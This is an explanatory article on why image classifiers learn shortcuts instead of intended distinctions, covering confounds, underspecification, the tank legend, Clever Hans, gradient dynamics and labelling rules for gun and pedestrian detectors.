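# Training data sufficiency and the intended distinction in safety-critical recognition

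## What a classifier learns from examples

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to a category. Security firms use classifiers to look for guns in camera footage, carmakers use them to find pedestrians, and armed forces use them to tell one kind of vehicle from another. Rather than write the classifier's rule by hand, people collect examples, label each one with the right answer, and run a procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. Whether the examples suffice therefore depends partly on how many there are and partly on whether a rule that fits them has to be the rule people wanted. A classifier can learn a different rule and still score well on the usual tests. Detectors, which also mark where an object is in the scene, have the same problems.

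### Training and testing

Each example is a pair: an input *x*, say a photograph, and a label *y*, say "tank" or "no tank". The classifier, nowadays usually a neural network, is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, written θ. A loss function ℓ gives each answer a penalty, which is large when the answer is far from the label and close to zero when it matches. Training changes the values little by little to lower the average penalty over all *n* training examples:

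$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the standard procedure and calls it empirical risk minimisation. The formula includes the inputs and labels but not the reason a photograph has its label.

A large network can fit its training examples perfectly, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it will classify new examples correctly. Engineers therefore shuffle the collection, train on one part and test on the rest. This is a same-source test, because both parts come from the same collection. The usual score is accuracy, the share of right answers. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between a miss, where the program fails to report something that is present, and a false alarm, where it reports something that is absent, though the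 two can have very different consequences. If one frame in a thousand shows a gun, a program that always answers "no gun" has an accuracy of 99.9% and misses every gun.

The test score predicts performance in use only if the inputs met in use resemble the collected examples. Formally, the training examples, the test examples and all future inputs must be independent draws from one probability distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from that distribution. Shuffling the collection before the split makes the assumption true of the training and test sets, but it doesn't ensure that future inputs come from the same distribution. It also spreads any peculiarity of the collection across both sets, so the test cannot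 reveal it.

### Two rules that fit the same photographs

Suppose a team takes 500 photographs of tanks, all in sunshine, and 500 of empty woods, all under cloud. The rules "answer *tank* if there is a tank" and "answer *tank* if the sun is out" both classify all 1,000 correctly, so both also score 100% on a random half held back for testing. The team wants the first rule, but nothing in the data favours it, and another 10,000 photographs taken in the same way would not help.

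The *intended distinction* is the difference that the people responsible want the classifier to use, here tank or no tank. Sunshine is a *confound*, a property of the data that correlates with the label but is not part of the intended distinction. (In causal statistics, "confounder" has the narrower meaning of a common cause of two correlated things.) A decision rule that relies on sunshine is a *shortcut*, and it fails when sunshine no longer correlates with tanks. *Underspecification* means that many different learned rules fit the training and test data equally well, so the data leave open which one the classifier learns.

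Whether a property is a confound depends on what people want the classifier to distinguish. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. The water in the background is a confound if the goal is to sort the pictures by kind of bird, but if the goal is to sort them by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird is the confound.

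Underspecification can be measured in real networks by training the same network many times and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. D'Amour and colleagues did this 50 times with ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. On the ordinary test, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on these copies. The lower average shows that all the networks handled pixelation badly. The wider spread is the sign of underspecification, because it shows that the networks had learned different rules despite scoring almost the same on the ordinary test.

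Real collections are rarely as clean as the thousand photographs, so in this example 5% of each class breaks the pattern. The table also includes a second test set, in which the presence of tanks is unrelated to the weather and half the days are sunny.

| Group | Same-source test | Weather unrelated to tanks | Result of the sun rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sun | 475 | 250 | right |
| Tank, cloud | 25 | 250 | miss |
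| Woods, cloud | 475 | 250 | right |
| Woods, sun | 25 | 250 | false alarm |

The sun rule scores 95% on the first test and 50% on the second. More generally, if a share *p* of the photographs show tanks and a share *s* are sunny, independently of each other, the rule's accuracy is *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*). When half the photographs show tanks, this is 50% whatever the weather. With tanks in 1% of photographs and sun in 30%, accuracy rises to about 70%, but the rule misses 70% of the tanks.

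Each row of the table is a *group*, a subset with the same label and the same value of the confound. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) treats it as a guide to performance when most cases in use come from the hardest group. The sun rule scores 95% overall on the test, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%, which can be computed if the weather was recorded for each example.

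With 50 exceptions in the data, the intended rule fits 5 points better than the sun rule. That may not be enough, because a network can also fit the data by using the sun rule and memorising the 50 exceptions. Something similar happened with Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. A network trained in the standard way fitted every group of the training data almost perfectly, but on the test it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. A pure background rule would have scored 0% in that group, so the network had also learned something about birds. Waterbirds is artificial, but the result was no better on ordinary photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and few of the blonds were men. Average accuracy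 there was 94.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was worse than chance, at 41.1%.

### The tank story

The traditional example of tanks and weather comes from a story that people in the field have told for decades. In a common version, researchers working for the US Army took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tested the network on its own photographs, and it did no better than chance. It turned out that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

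This probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to the early 1990s. They differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, whether the tanks stood in sun or under cloud, and whether the giveaway was the sky, the shadows or the film development. None of them can be traced to a report. The earliest printed version in the collection is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of artificial intelligence, who called the story a "legend". In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman noted that Hubert Dreyfus used nearly the same words in a 1992 book but left out "legend".

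The legend probably began with a question from the audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks in a picture. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. Branwen guesses that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published on the recognition of tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. If so, the legend is unfair to them, because their project considered a processing step that removes absolute brightness, and Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports.

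Branwen quotes a real case from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map (an image of which pixels influence the answer) showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich advises randomising the order of work even when one has no particular confound in mind.

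Branwen also thinks that the story exaggerates the danger today. Engineers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training pictures at random, which makes overall brightness a poor cue, and a classifier moved to another dataset usually loses only part of its accuracy. In one example on the list, a car classifier fell from 57% to 36%. The argument seems right about brightness, but it is much less reassuring about confounds that nobody thought to vary. A loss of 21 points would also be serious in a pedestrian detector.

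Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested a confound of that sort. They recompressed the ImageNet training pictures so that each category tended to have a particular one of 22 settings of JPEG, the common image format. As they strengthened the link between category and setting, the network's accuracy rose on test pictures that had the same link. Its accuracy on the original test pictures fell noticeably once the link was strong. As with the sun rule, the network relied on a feature that happened to match the category in training, but the traces of JPEG settings are largely invisible to the eye. Such links also arise without anyone creating them. In a large set of captioned web pictures, the researchers found that photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

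### Clever Hans and the separating test

Answering Fredkin's objection requires a test on which a classifier that detects tanks and one that detects brightness would give different answers. The model for such a test comes from psychology. In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for trickery and correctly found that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was not cheating. That left two explanations, that Hans knew the answers or that he responded to something the questioner did. In an ordinary performance the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, so both explanations predicted the same taps.

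In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested whether the horse Hans was solving problems or reading cues from his questioner. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was correct in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew the number, but in 8% of 49 tests if nobody present could see it. For sums, Pfungst and Hans's owner, von Osten, each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered about 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the failures.

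The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then deliberately gave the cue at the wrong moment. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind had the same result. They are stronger evidence than Hans's failures, because a horse might fail for many reasons, but a wrong answer that matches a false cue has few other explanations. The equivalent evidence for a tank classifier would be that it labels a sunny photograph of empty woods "tank".

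A test that doesn't fully block the horse's view can hide the effect. Pfungst had first used smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests he could not tell whether Hans had seen around them. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 tests in which he certainly saw nothing, and in 72% of the doubtful ones. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unseen, which makes Hans right in about 34 of 64 tests and suggests that he could answer about half the questions without seeing. A test set that is supposed to lack a confound but retains traces of it would similarly overstate how well a classifier works without that confound.

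### Shortcut learning and its neighbours

Reports like these long appeared in separate literatures, under names such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argued that they all described symptoms of one problem, which it called shortcut learning. Its examples include networks that failed to recognise cows on a beach, and a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray and did poorly on scans from new hospitals. It also describes rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

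Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also pass a test on new examples from the same source, and only some of those pass a shifted test, which uses examples gathered under different conditions. A shortcut is a rule that passes the same-source test and fails the shifted one. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the arrangement no longer held. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would all have passed the same-source test.

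The nesting also separates shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule, such as a memorised list of the training photographs, fits the training data but fails on held-back data from the same source, whereas a shortcut passes both tests. Branwen points out that some people who tell the tank story confuse the two and say the network failed on the held-back photographs.

Shortcut features still have no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes, and several proposed definitions fit the first thousand photographs poorly. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require that the confound occur with more than one label, but in those photographs the sun occurs only with tanks. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects to their definition because a perfect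 correlation can be spurious too. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that, in training, the confound carry information about the label beyond what the intended feature carries. The sun adds none, because the presence of a tank already determines the label.

The disagreement matters in practice because it corresponds to two problems that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish. In the first, the confound improves prediction on the collected data. Surgical ink around a skin lesion, for example, records a doctor's suspicion, which may be based on things the picture does not show, so a classifier has to use the ink to get the best possible same-source score. In the second, the intended feature would suffice, but the data do not single it out. A builder can hope to fix the second problem without losing accuracy on the same-source test, but can expect some loss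 when fixing the first.

Label error is a separate fault in which an example has the wrong label, such as a photograph of a half-hidden tank labeled "empty woods". Even the intended rule is then scored as wrong on that example. The two faults can occur together, as in Waterbirds, for which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports results with both the original labels and corrected ones. Small groups are most affected, since six wrong labels in a group of 56 pictures are more than a tenth of the total.

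An opponent may attack a classifier in use by changing an image by amounts too small to see, so that the classifier gives a different answer. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. Geirhos and colleagues interpret adversarial examples partly as a consequence of shortcuts, because the changes act on patterns that predict the label but that people do not perceive. An opponent may also plant a confound in the training data, which is one form of data poisoning, and the classifier then learns a shortcut that the opponent designed. With a good sample of the operating conditions (the places, weather, sensors and people among which the classifier is meant to work), developers can estimate how often accidental confounds stop predicting the label. But an opponent picks the cases where the classifier fails, so an error rate from such a sample gives no assurance against an attack.

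## Why training favours a shortcut

A network trained on the tank photographs may rely mostly on the sun even when 50 exceptions make the tank rule fit better. This can happen because training uses gradient descent, which starts from arbitrary values and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest at that moment. It never compares finished rules with each other. A confound that lowers the loss quickly therefore gains influence early and can keep it even if the intended feature predicts the label better.

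### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, so a feature that agrees with the label in 90% of examples has a predictivity of 0.9. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, and it covers whatever makes the network use the feature more than its predictivity would justify. In chest X-rays, for example, a collapsed lung can be hard to see, but many images in the popular datasets show patients after treatment, with a chest drain in plain view. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes how a network can learn the drain as a sign of the disease and then do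 worse on untreated patients.

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial examples from two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut, so that they could vary predictivity and availability independently. They set each feature's predictivity by choosing how often its number's sign matched the label, and its availability by choosing how strongly the number showed up in the input. They then compared trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data and counted any extra reliance on the shortcut as bias. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. They also relied more on the shortcut when it was less predictive but sufficiently available.

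The same thing happened with images when the researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A standard image network (ResNet-18) tended to rely on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less predictive of the two. This matters for photographs because the background usually covers more of the frame than the object. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high fills about 0.05% of a full-HD frame, and the street fills most of the rest.

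Hermann and colleagues also used pictures from Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. The network's accuracy depended on the background much more than the optimal classifier's did. When they enlarged the bird, or removed patches or colour from the background, accuracy improved on birds in the "wrong" surroundings. These edits changed availability directly, so availability was a cause of the errors here.

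### The first step of training, and the later ones

Logistic regression, about the simplest classifier that people train by gradient descent, shows how this can come about. It multiplies each feature *x*ⱼ by a weight *w*ⱼ, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), and each step pushes a weight in proportion to

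$$\text{push on } w_j = \text{mean of } \frac{y\,x_j}{1+e^{ys}}$$

If all weights start at zero, every score is zero and the denominator is 2, so the first push is half the mean of label times feature. Suppose the intended feature has size 1 and always has the same sign as the label, while the confound has size 3 and the right sign in 95% of examples. The intended feature's push is 0.5 and the confound's is ½ × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35, so the confound's weight grows 2.7 times as fast. The classifier multiplies each weight by the feature's size again when it computes the score. After one step, the confound therefore contributes 8.1 times as much to the score as the intended feature, and the classifier gets every example wrong where the two conflict.

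The table follows the calculation further, with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Contribution of intended feature | Contribution of confound | Answer where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.41 | wrong |
| 50 | 0.7 | 2.4 | wrong |
| about 230 | 1.85 | 1.85 | tie |
| 100,000 | 8.4 | 1.5 | right |

The denominator explains the slow recovery. Once the classifier gives an example a high score on the correct side, *ys* is large and the example hardly changes any weight. By step 50, the 95% of examples that the confound classifies correctly have less than a tenth of their initial effect on the weights. They would have strengthened the intended feature too, but the confound already gives them high scores on the correct side. Most of the remaining change comes from the 5% of exceptions, which reduce the confound's weight and increase the intended feature's.

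The confound's weight peaks at about 0.8, then falls and settles near 0.49. The intended feature overtakes it only because its own weight keeps growing, though ever more slowly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove for a broader class of such tasks that the confound's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. The share shrinks more slowly when the confound is more strongly linked to the label. In this example, the confound still contributes 18% as much as the intended feature after 100,000 steps, and 14% after a million.

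This appears to conflict with another result of Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear models such as this one were nearly unbiased and that networks with hidden layers were not. In their data, however, both features were sometimes wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives the solution that logistic regression reaches in that case, given unlimited data and features that err independently. A feature that is right with probability *p* contributes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the score regardless of its size, which affects only how training reaches that solution. An intended feature that is right 98% of the time contributes 3.9 and a confound that is right 95% of the time contributes 2.9, so the model follows the intended feature when the two disagree. Two such confounds together contribute 5.9, which is enough to override it.

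But if the training data contain no exceptions, as with the first thousand tank photographs, Alavi shows that each feature's eventual contribution is proportional to the square of its size. A confound three times as large as the intended feature therefore contributes nine times as much.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of a wide network if two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples.

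In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting restored the curved boundary.

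The paper also discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can get every answer right by finding the arrows, which leaves no errors to learn chess from, even though the book still contains the information. Learning the arrow does little harm in itself, but the network then fails to learn chess. This starvation can also be useful, because a network that stops early on a reliable feature is less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Whether it helps or hurts depends on whether the dominant feature will still match the label when the network is in use.

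### Simplicity bias

Simplicity also makes a feature more available, as size and frequency do. Networks tend to learn simple decision rules before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. Many researchers think this bias helps explain why networks with far more adjustable values than training examples generalise at all.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature as simpler the fewer straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible using it. They joined pairs of pictures, one above the other. In one class a handwritten 0 stood above a car, and in the other a handwritten 1 stood above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. To see which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half at random across the test pictures. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance,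 but shuffling the vehicles had no effect, so the network had ignored the vehicles.

Networks can favour the simplest feature even when, unlike the digit, it does not predict the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which the simplest feature could reach only 95% accuracy and the more complex features could reach 100%, and the networks still relied exclusively on the simplest one. This lowered their accuracy even on test data from the same source. Training several networks and combining their answers did not solve the problem, presumably because they shared the preference. These datasets exaggerate the contrast between simple and complex features, so they show that the bias can be this extreme, not that it usually is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later gave a rigorous account of the bias for networks with one hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer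 Neural Networks*.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network can do worse on one group than another because the first is harder for it to learn, even with equal numbers of examples and no obvious shortcut. A gun detector trained on equal numbers of daytime and night-time recordings might therefore still do worse at night.

### Texture bias

The best-known claim about which features image networks rely on comes from a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and others. They made pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface texture, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, mostly classified them by texture. This suggested that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, which seemed to explain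 why they might mistake a hairless cat, with its wrinkled skin, for an elephant.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image, and that it also included colours and parts of the outline. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which could have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, instead of setting two against each other, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories.

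| Share of original accuracy kept | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed away | 80% | | |
| Picture cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled | 83% | | |
| Picture cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled | 28% | 62% | 76% |

The coarse shuffle destroys an object's overall outline and the fine one also breaks up its parts, so the authors conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. The comparison is somewhat uneven. By the paper's own measures, a smoothing filter with almost the same settings left about half the texture, whereas the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. An accuracy of 80% after smoothing therefore doesn't rule out heavy use of texture. The two experiments also measure different things, since one tests which cue a network follows when cues conflict and the other tests how much accuracy it loses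 when a cue is removed. Both are compatible with a network that uses small details much more than people do. Such a network might recognise a vehicle by its surface or a fragment of its track, and these details may change with mud, paint or a new camera.

The cue a network relies on most also depends on the field. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A builder therefore can't assume that a bias measured on ImageNet holds for aerial pictures of tanks.

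### Is the fault in the data or in the training objective?

In the logistic regression example, the intended feature eventually outweighed the confound. It did not in a similar experiment by Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reported in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their intended feature also had size 1 and was always right, and their confound had size 10 and was right 90% of the time. The important difference is that they added 298 columns of random noise. The classifier got all 1,000 training examples right, but even after 50,000 passes through the data, it scored under 40% on a test where the confound was right only 10% of the time.

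The classifier used the confound for most examples and memorised the roughly 100 exceptions by their noise values, so it could fit the training data with little use of the intended feature. On new examples, where the noise is different, it was right about 90% of the time when the confound agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't. This did not require an oversized model, as the classifier had 300 weights and 1,000 examples. Photographs contain plenty of irrelevant detail that a classifier can use in the same way as the noise.

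Puli and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the training objective. When some set of weights can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights, by sum of squares, that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A confound of size 10 reaches a score of 1 with a weight of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum of squares. The intended feature needs a weight of 1, which adds 1. Handling the exceptions through noise increases the sum for the confound, but with enough noise columns the total stays below 1. The researchers prove that a classifier required to give every example the *same* score, rather than at least a minimum, would use only the intended feature in this set-up.

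Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the data. They studied tasks that should be easy because the intended feature always suffices, and found two "skews" that a confound introduces. The statistical skew appears in the logistic regression example, where the majority of examples dominates the early steps. To isolate it, the researchers took a set of pictures with equal groups and copied those in which the confound matched the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the confound.

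The geometric skew arises because a classifier needs larger weights to separate many real pictures than to separate a few. It can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the confound for the majority and a small additional rule for the exceptions. If *r* is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the data, then the max-margin classifier puts a weight of at least 1 − 2√*r* on a confound of size 1. For *r* = 0.04, this minimum is 0.6. As the confound's link with the label disappears, *r* approaches 1 and the weight on the confound approaches zero. The researchers prove that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the confound if neither skew is present.

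Both accounts depend on a correlated confound and on a preference for small weights, and removing either one solves the problem in the simple models. The practical disagreement is about whether to change the data or the training objective. One argument for changing the objective is that nobody can balance the data for a confound that nobody has noticed. *Gradient Starvation* offers some support for this approach. With the same celebrity photographs and an added penalty on the network's outputs, accuracy in the worst group (blond men) rose from 40% to 83%. Later methods of this kind belong in the discussion of how to remove shortcuts.

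But a new objective has limits that data can overcome. Puli and colleagues assume that the intended feature determines every label, which isn't true when labels are wrong or objects are half hidden. The objective also needs examples where the shortcut fails. The first thousand tank photographs included none, so a classifier could give each photograph the same score whether it used the tank or the sun. Someone has to supply photographs that separate the two or build in the knowledge that weather is irrelevant.

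### Meaningless features that really predict

A network that takes a shortcut may still have learned something true about the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many patterns people cannot interpret are highly predictive. They call these patterns non-robust features because tiny changes to the picture can reverse them. In one experiment, they altered pictures imperceptibly so that a network assigned them to another class, then labelled them with that class. The labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary ones with correct labels. The imperceptible patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes.

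If this is right, a strange-looking feature is not necessarily a shortcut. It may correlate with the label in every natural photograph and fail only when an adversary alters the image. A network that uses it makes no statistical mistake, even though people want the network to draw a different distinction. Finding that a classifier uses an uninterpretable pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that it will fail at a new site.

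Later papers narrow the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some non-robust features are small patterns that occur together with meaningful ones, while others are artefacts of the dataset and independent of anything meaningful. These artefacts are confounds in the ordinary sense. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no predictive feature at all and exploit blind spots of one particular trained network. To tell a harmless oddity from a confound, one still has to test the classifier on data in which the pattern no longer predicts the label.

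### What the random seed decides

The biases described so far make some rules more likely than others, but they don't determine the outcome. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their 50-network ImageNet experiment in several other fields. This time the random choices came at the start of training or of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a specific task). They then gave each group of models a stress test, designed to reveal a particular weakness.

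| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 large image networks, pretrained on about 300 million pictures | 86.2% right, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2% right, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 language models that rate how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of the model's gender associations with the share of women in each profession: 0.3 to 0.7 |
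| 100 language models that work out what a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% right | Same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The effect also appears on individual pictures. Any two of the 50 ImageNet networks disagreed, on average, on 16% of ordinary test pictures but on 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Disagreement rose partly because ObjectNet is harder.

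The medical cases are closer to the problem of a new installation. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' scores varied more on those 287 images than on the ordinary test, and by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had almost the same confidence scores as each other on images from the four familiar camera types, but clearly different scores on images from the new one. Ten networks for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for one skin type (p = 0.03) but not for another that the researchers had singled out (p = 0.29). The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

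Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, went further by deliberately searching for different rules. They trained several models at once on the same data and penalised them for responding to the same changes in the input. On a task of answering questions about pictures, this produced three models that gave the same answers for most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the image. Teney and colleagues conclude, contrary to some earlier suggestions, that without further assumptions, ordinary test scores cannot identify the model that will work best under new conditions.

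They also observe that different starting values don't always produce substantially different models. If networks retrained with new seeds vary widely on a stress test, that therefore reveals underspecification, but a narrow spread is much weaker evidence against it, because a very available confound could lead every run to the same shortcut. Fifty networks trained on the first thousand tank photographs might all learn the sun rule and agree perfectly.

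### Architecture and model size

Recent work suggests that the choice of network affects how severe the problem is but doesn't remove it, and that how the network is trained can matter as much. In Burgert and colleagues' experiments, modern training more than doubled the accuracy that a ResNet-50 kept on finely shuffled pictures. Switching to a newer convolutional design, ConvNeXtV2, raised it only from 62% to 65%. Several other recent designs still depended heavily on local shape.

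*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. Both relied more on shortcuts when trained from scratch than when pretrained and then fine-tuned. On two of the datasets, training from scratch moved the representation of the confound to earlier layers in transformers and to later layers in convolutional networks. This difference matters mainly to someone trying to remove the confound.

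Training settings also affect which features a model learns. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added a small white square to simple pictures, in a different position for each class, and found that small training steps favoured the real features of the class. That result comes from small benchmark pictures with an artificial cue, so it may not carry over to a large detector. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) covers six families of modern image models and examines whether the reliability of a misleading cue predicts how much models within a family depend on it. Its main measure is accuracy on pictures where the cue and the object conflict.

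There is less evidence on model size, and most of it is older. Hermann and colleagues found that adding layers increased the bias towards an available shortcut in their artificial data. D'Amour and colleagues found that large pretrained image networks were far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test reported for both, but their results were not consistently more uniform. Their standard deviation was lower than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures (0.8 points against 2.4) but higher on pictures with altered contrast (1.9 against 0.8). The large networks also had far more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. A larger pretrained model is probably a better starting point for a weapon or pedestrian detector, but its builder still needs data that separate the object from whatever usually accompanies it.

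## Defining the category before collecting data

A team has to define "gun" and "pedestrian" before it can collect data that separate either one from its usual surroundings. Toy pistols, holstered pistols and people pushing bicycles are all debatable cases. If the team doesn't decide how to label them, each labeller will, and the intended distinction becomes whatever the labellers chose. A same-source test can't reveal this, because its labels come from the same people.

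### Writing the labelling rule

Which borderline cases matter depends on what happens after the classifier answers. Suppose a school wants a detector that alerts a guard, who then looks at the picture. The rule might begin like this:

| Case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pistol in a hand, partly covered | gun | This is the case the school fears most |
| Realistic toy pistol | gun | The guard can't tell either, and a false alarm costs one look |
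| Pistol in a police officer's holster | gun, with a separate tag | The school may later want to suppress these alerts |
| Dark umbrella, drill or phone | not a gun | The detector will meet these every day |
| Object less than 10 pixels long | cannot tell | Nobody can label it reliably |

If the detector locked the doors by itself, false alarms would do more harm, and the school might need a better camera rather than a different rule for toys.

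*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a template that records each labelling instruction with the reason for it. In its example, a pedestrian's lower half is hidden. The labeller must draw the box around the full estimated body, including the feet, because the software that predicts the person's path needs the point where they touch the ground. Knowing the reason helps a labeller with cases that the rule doesn't cover. A later team can also use it to see when the rule no longer applies. For example, a detector that only raises an alarm doesn't need the feet.

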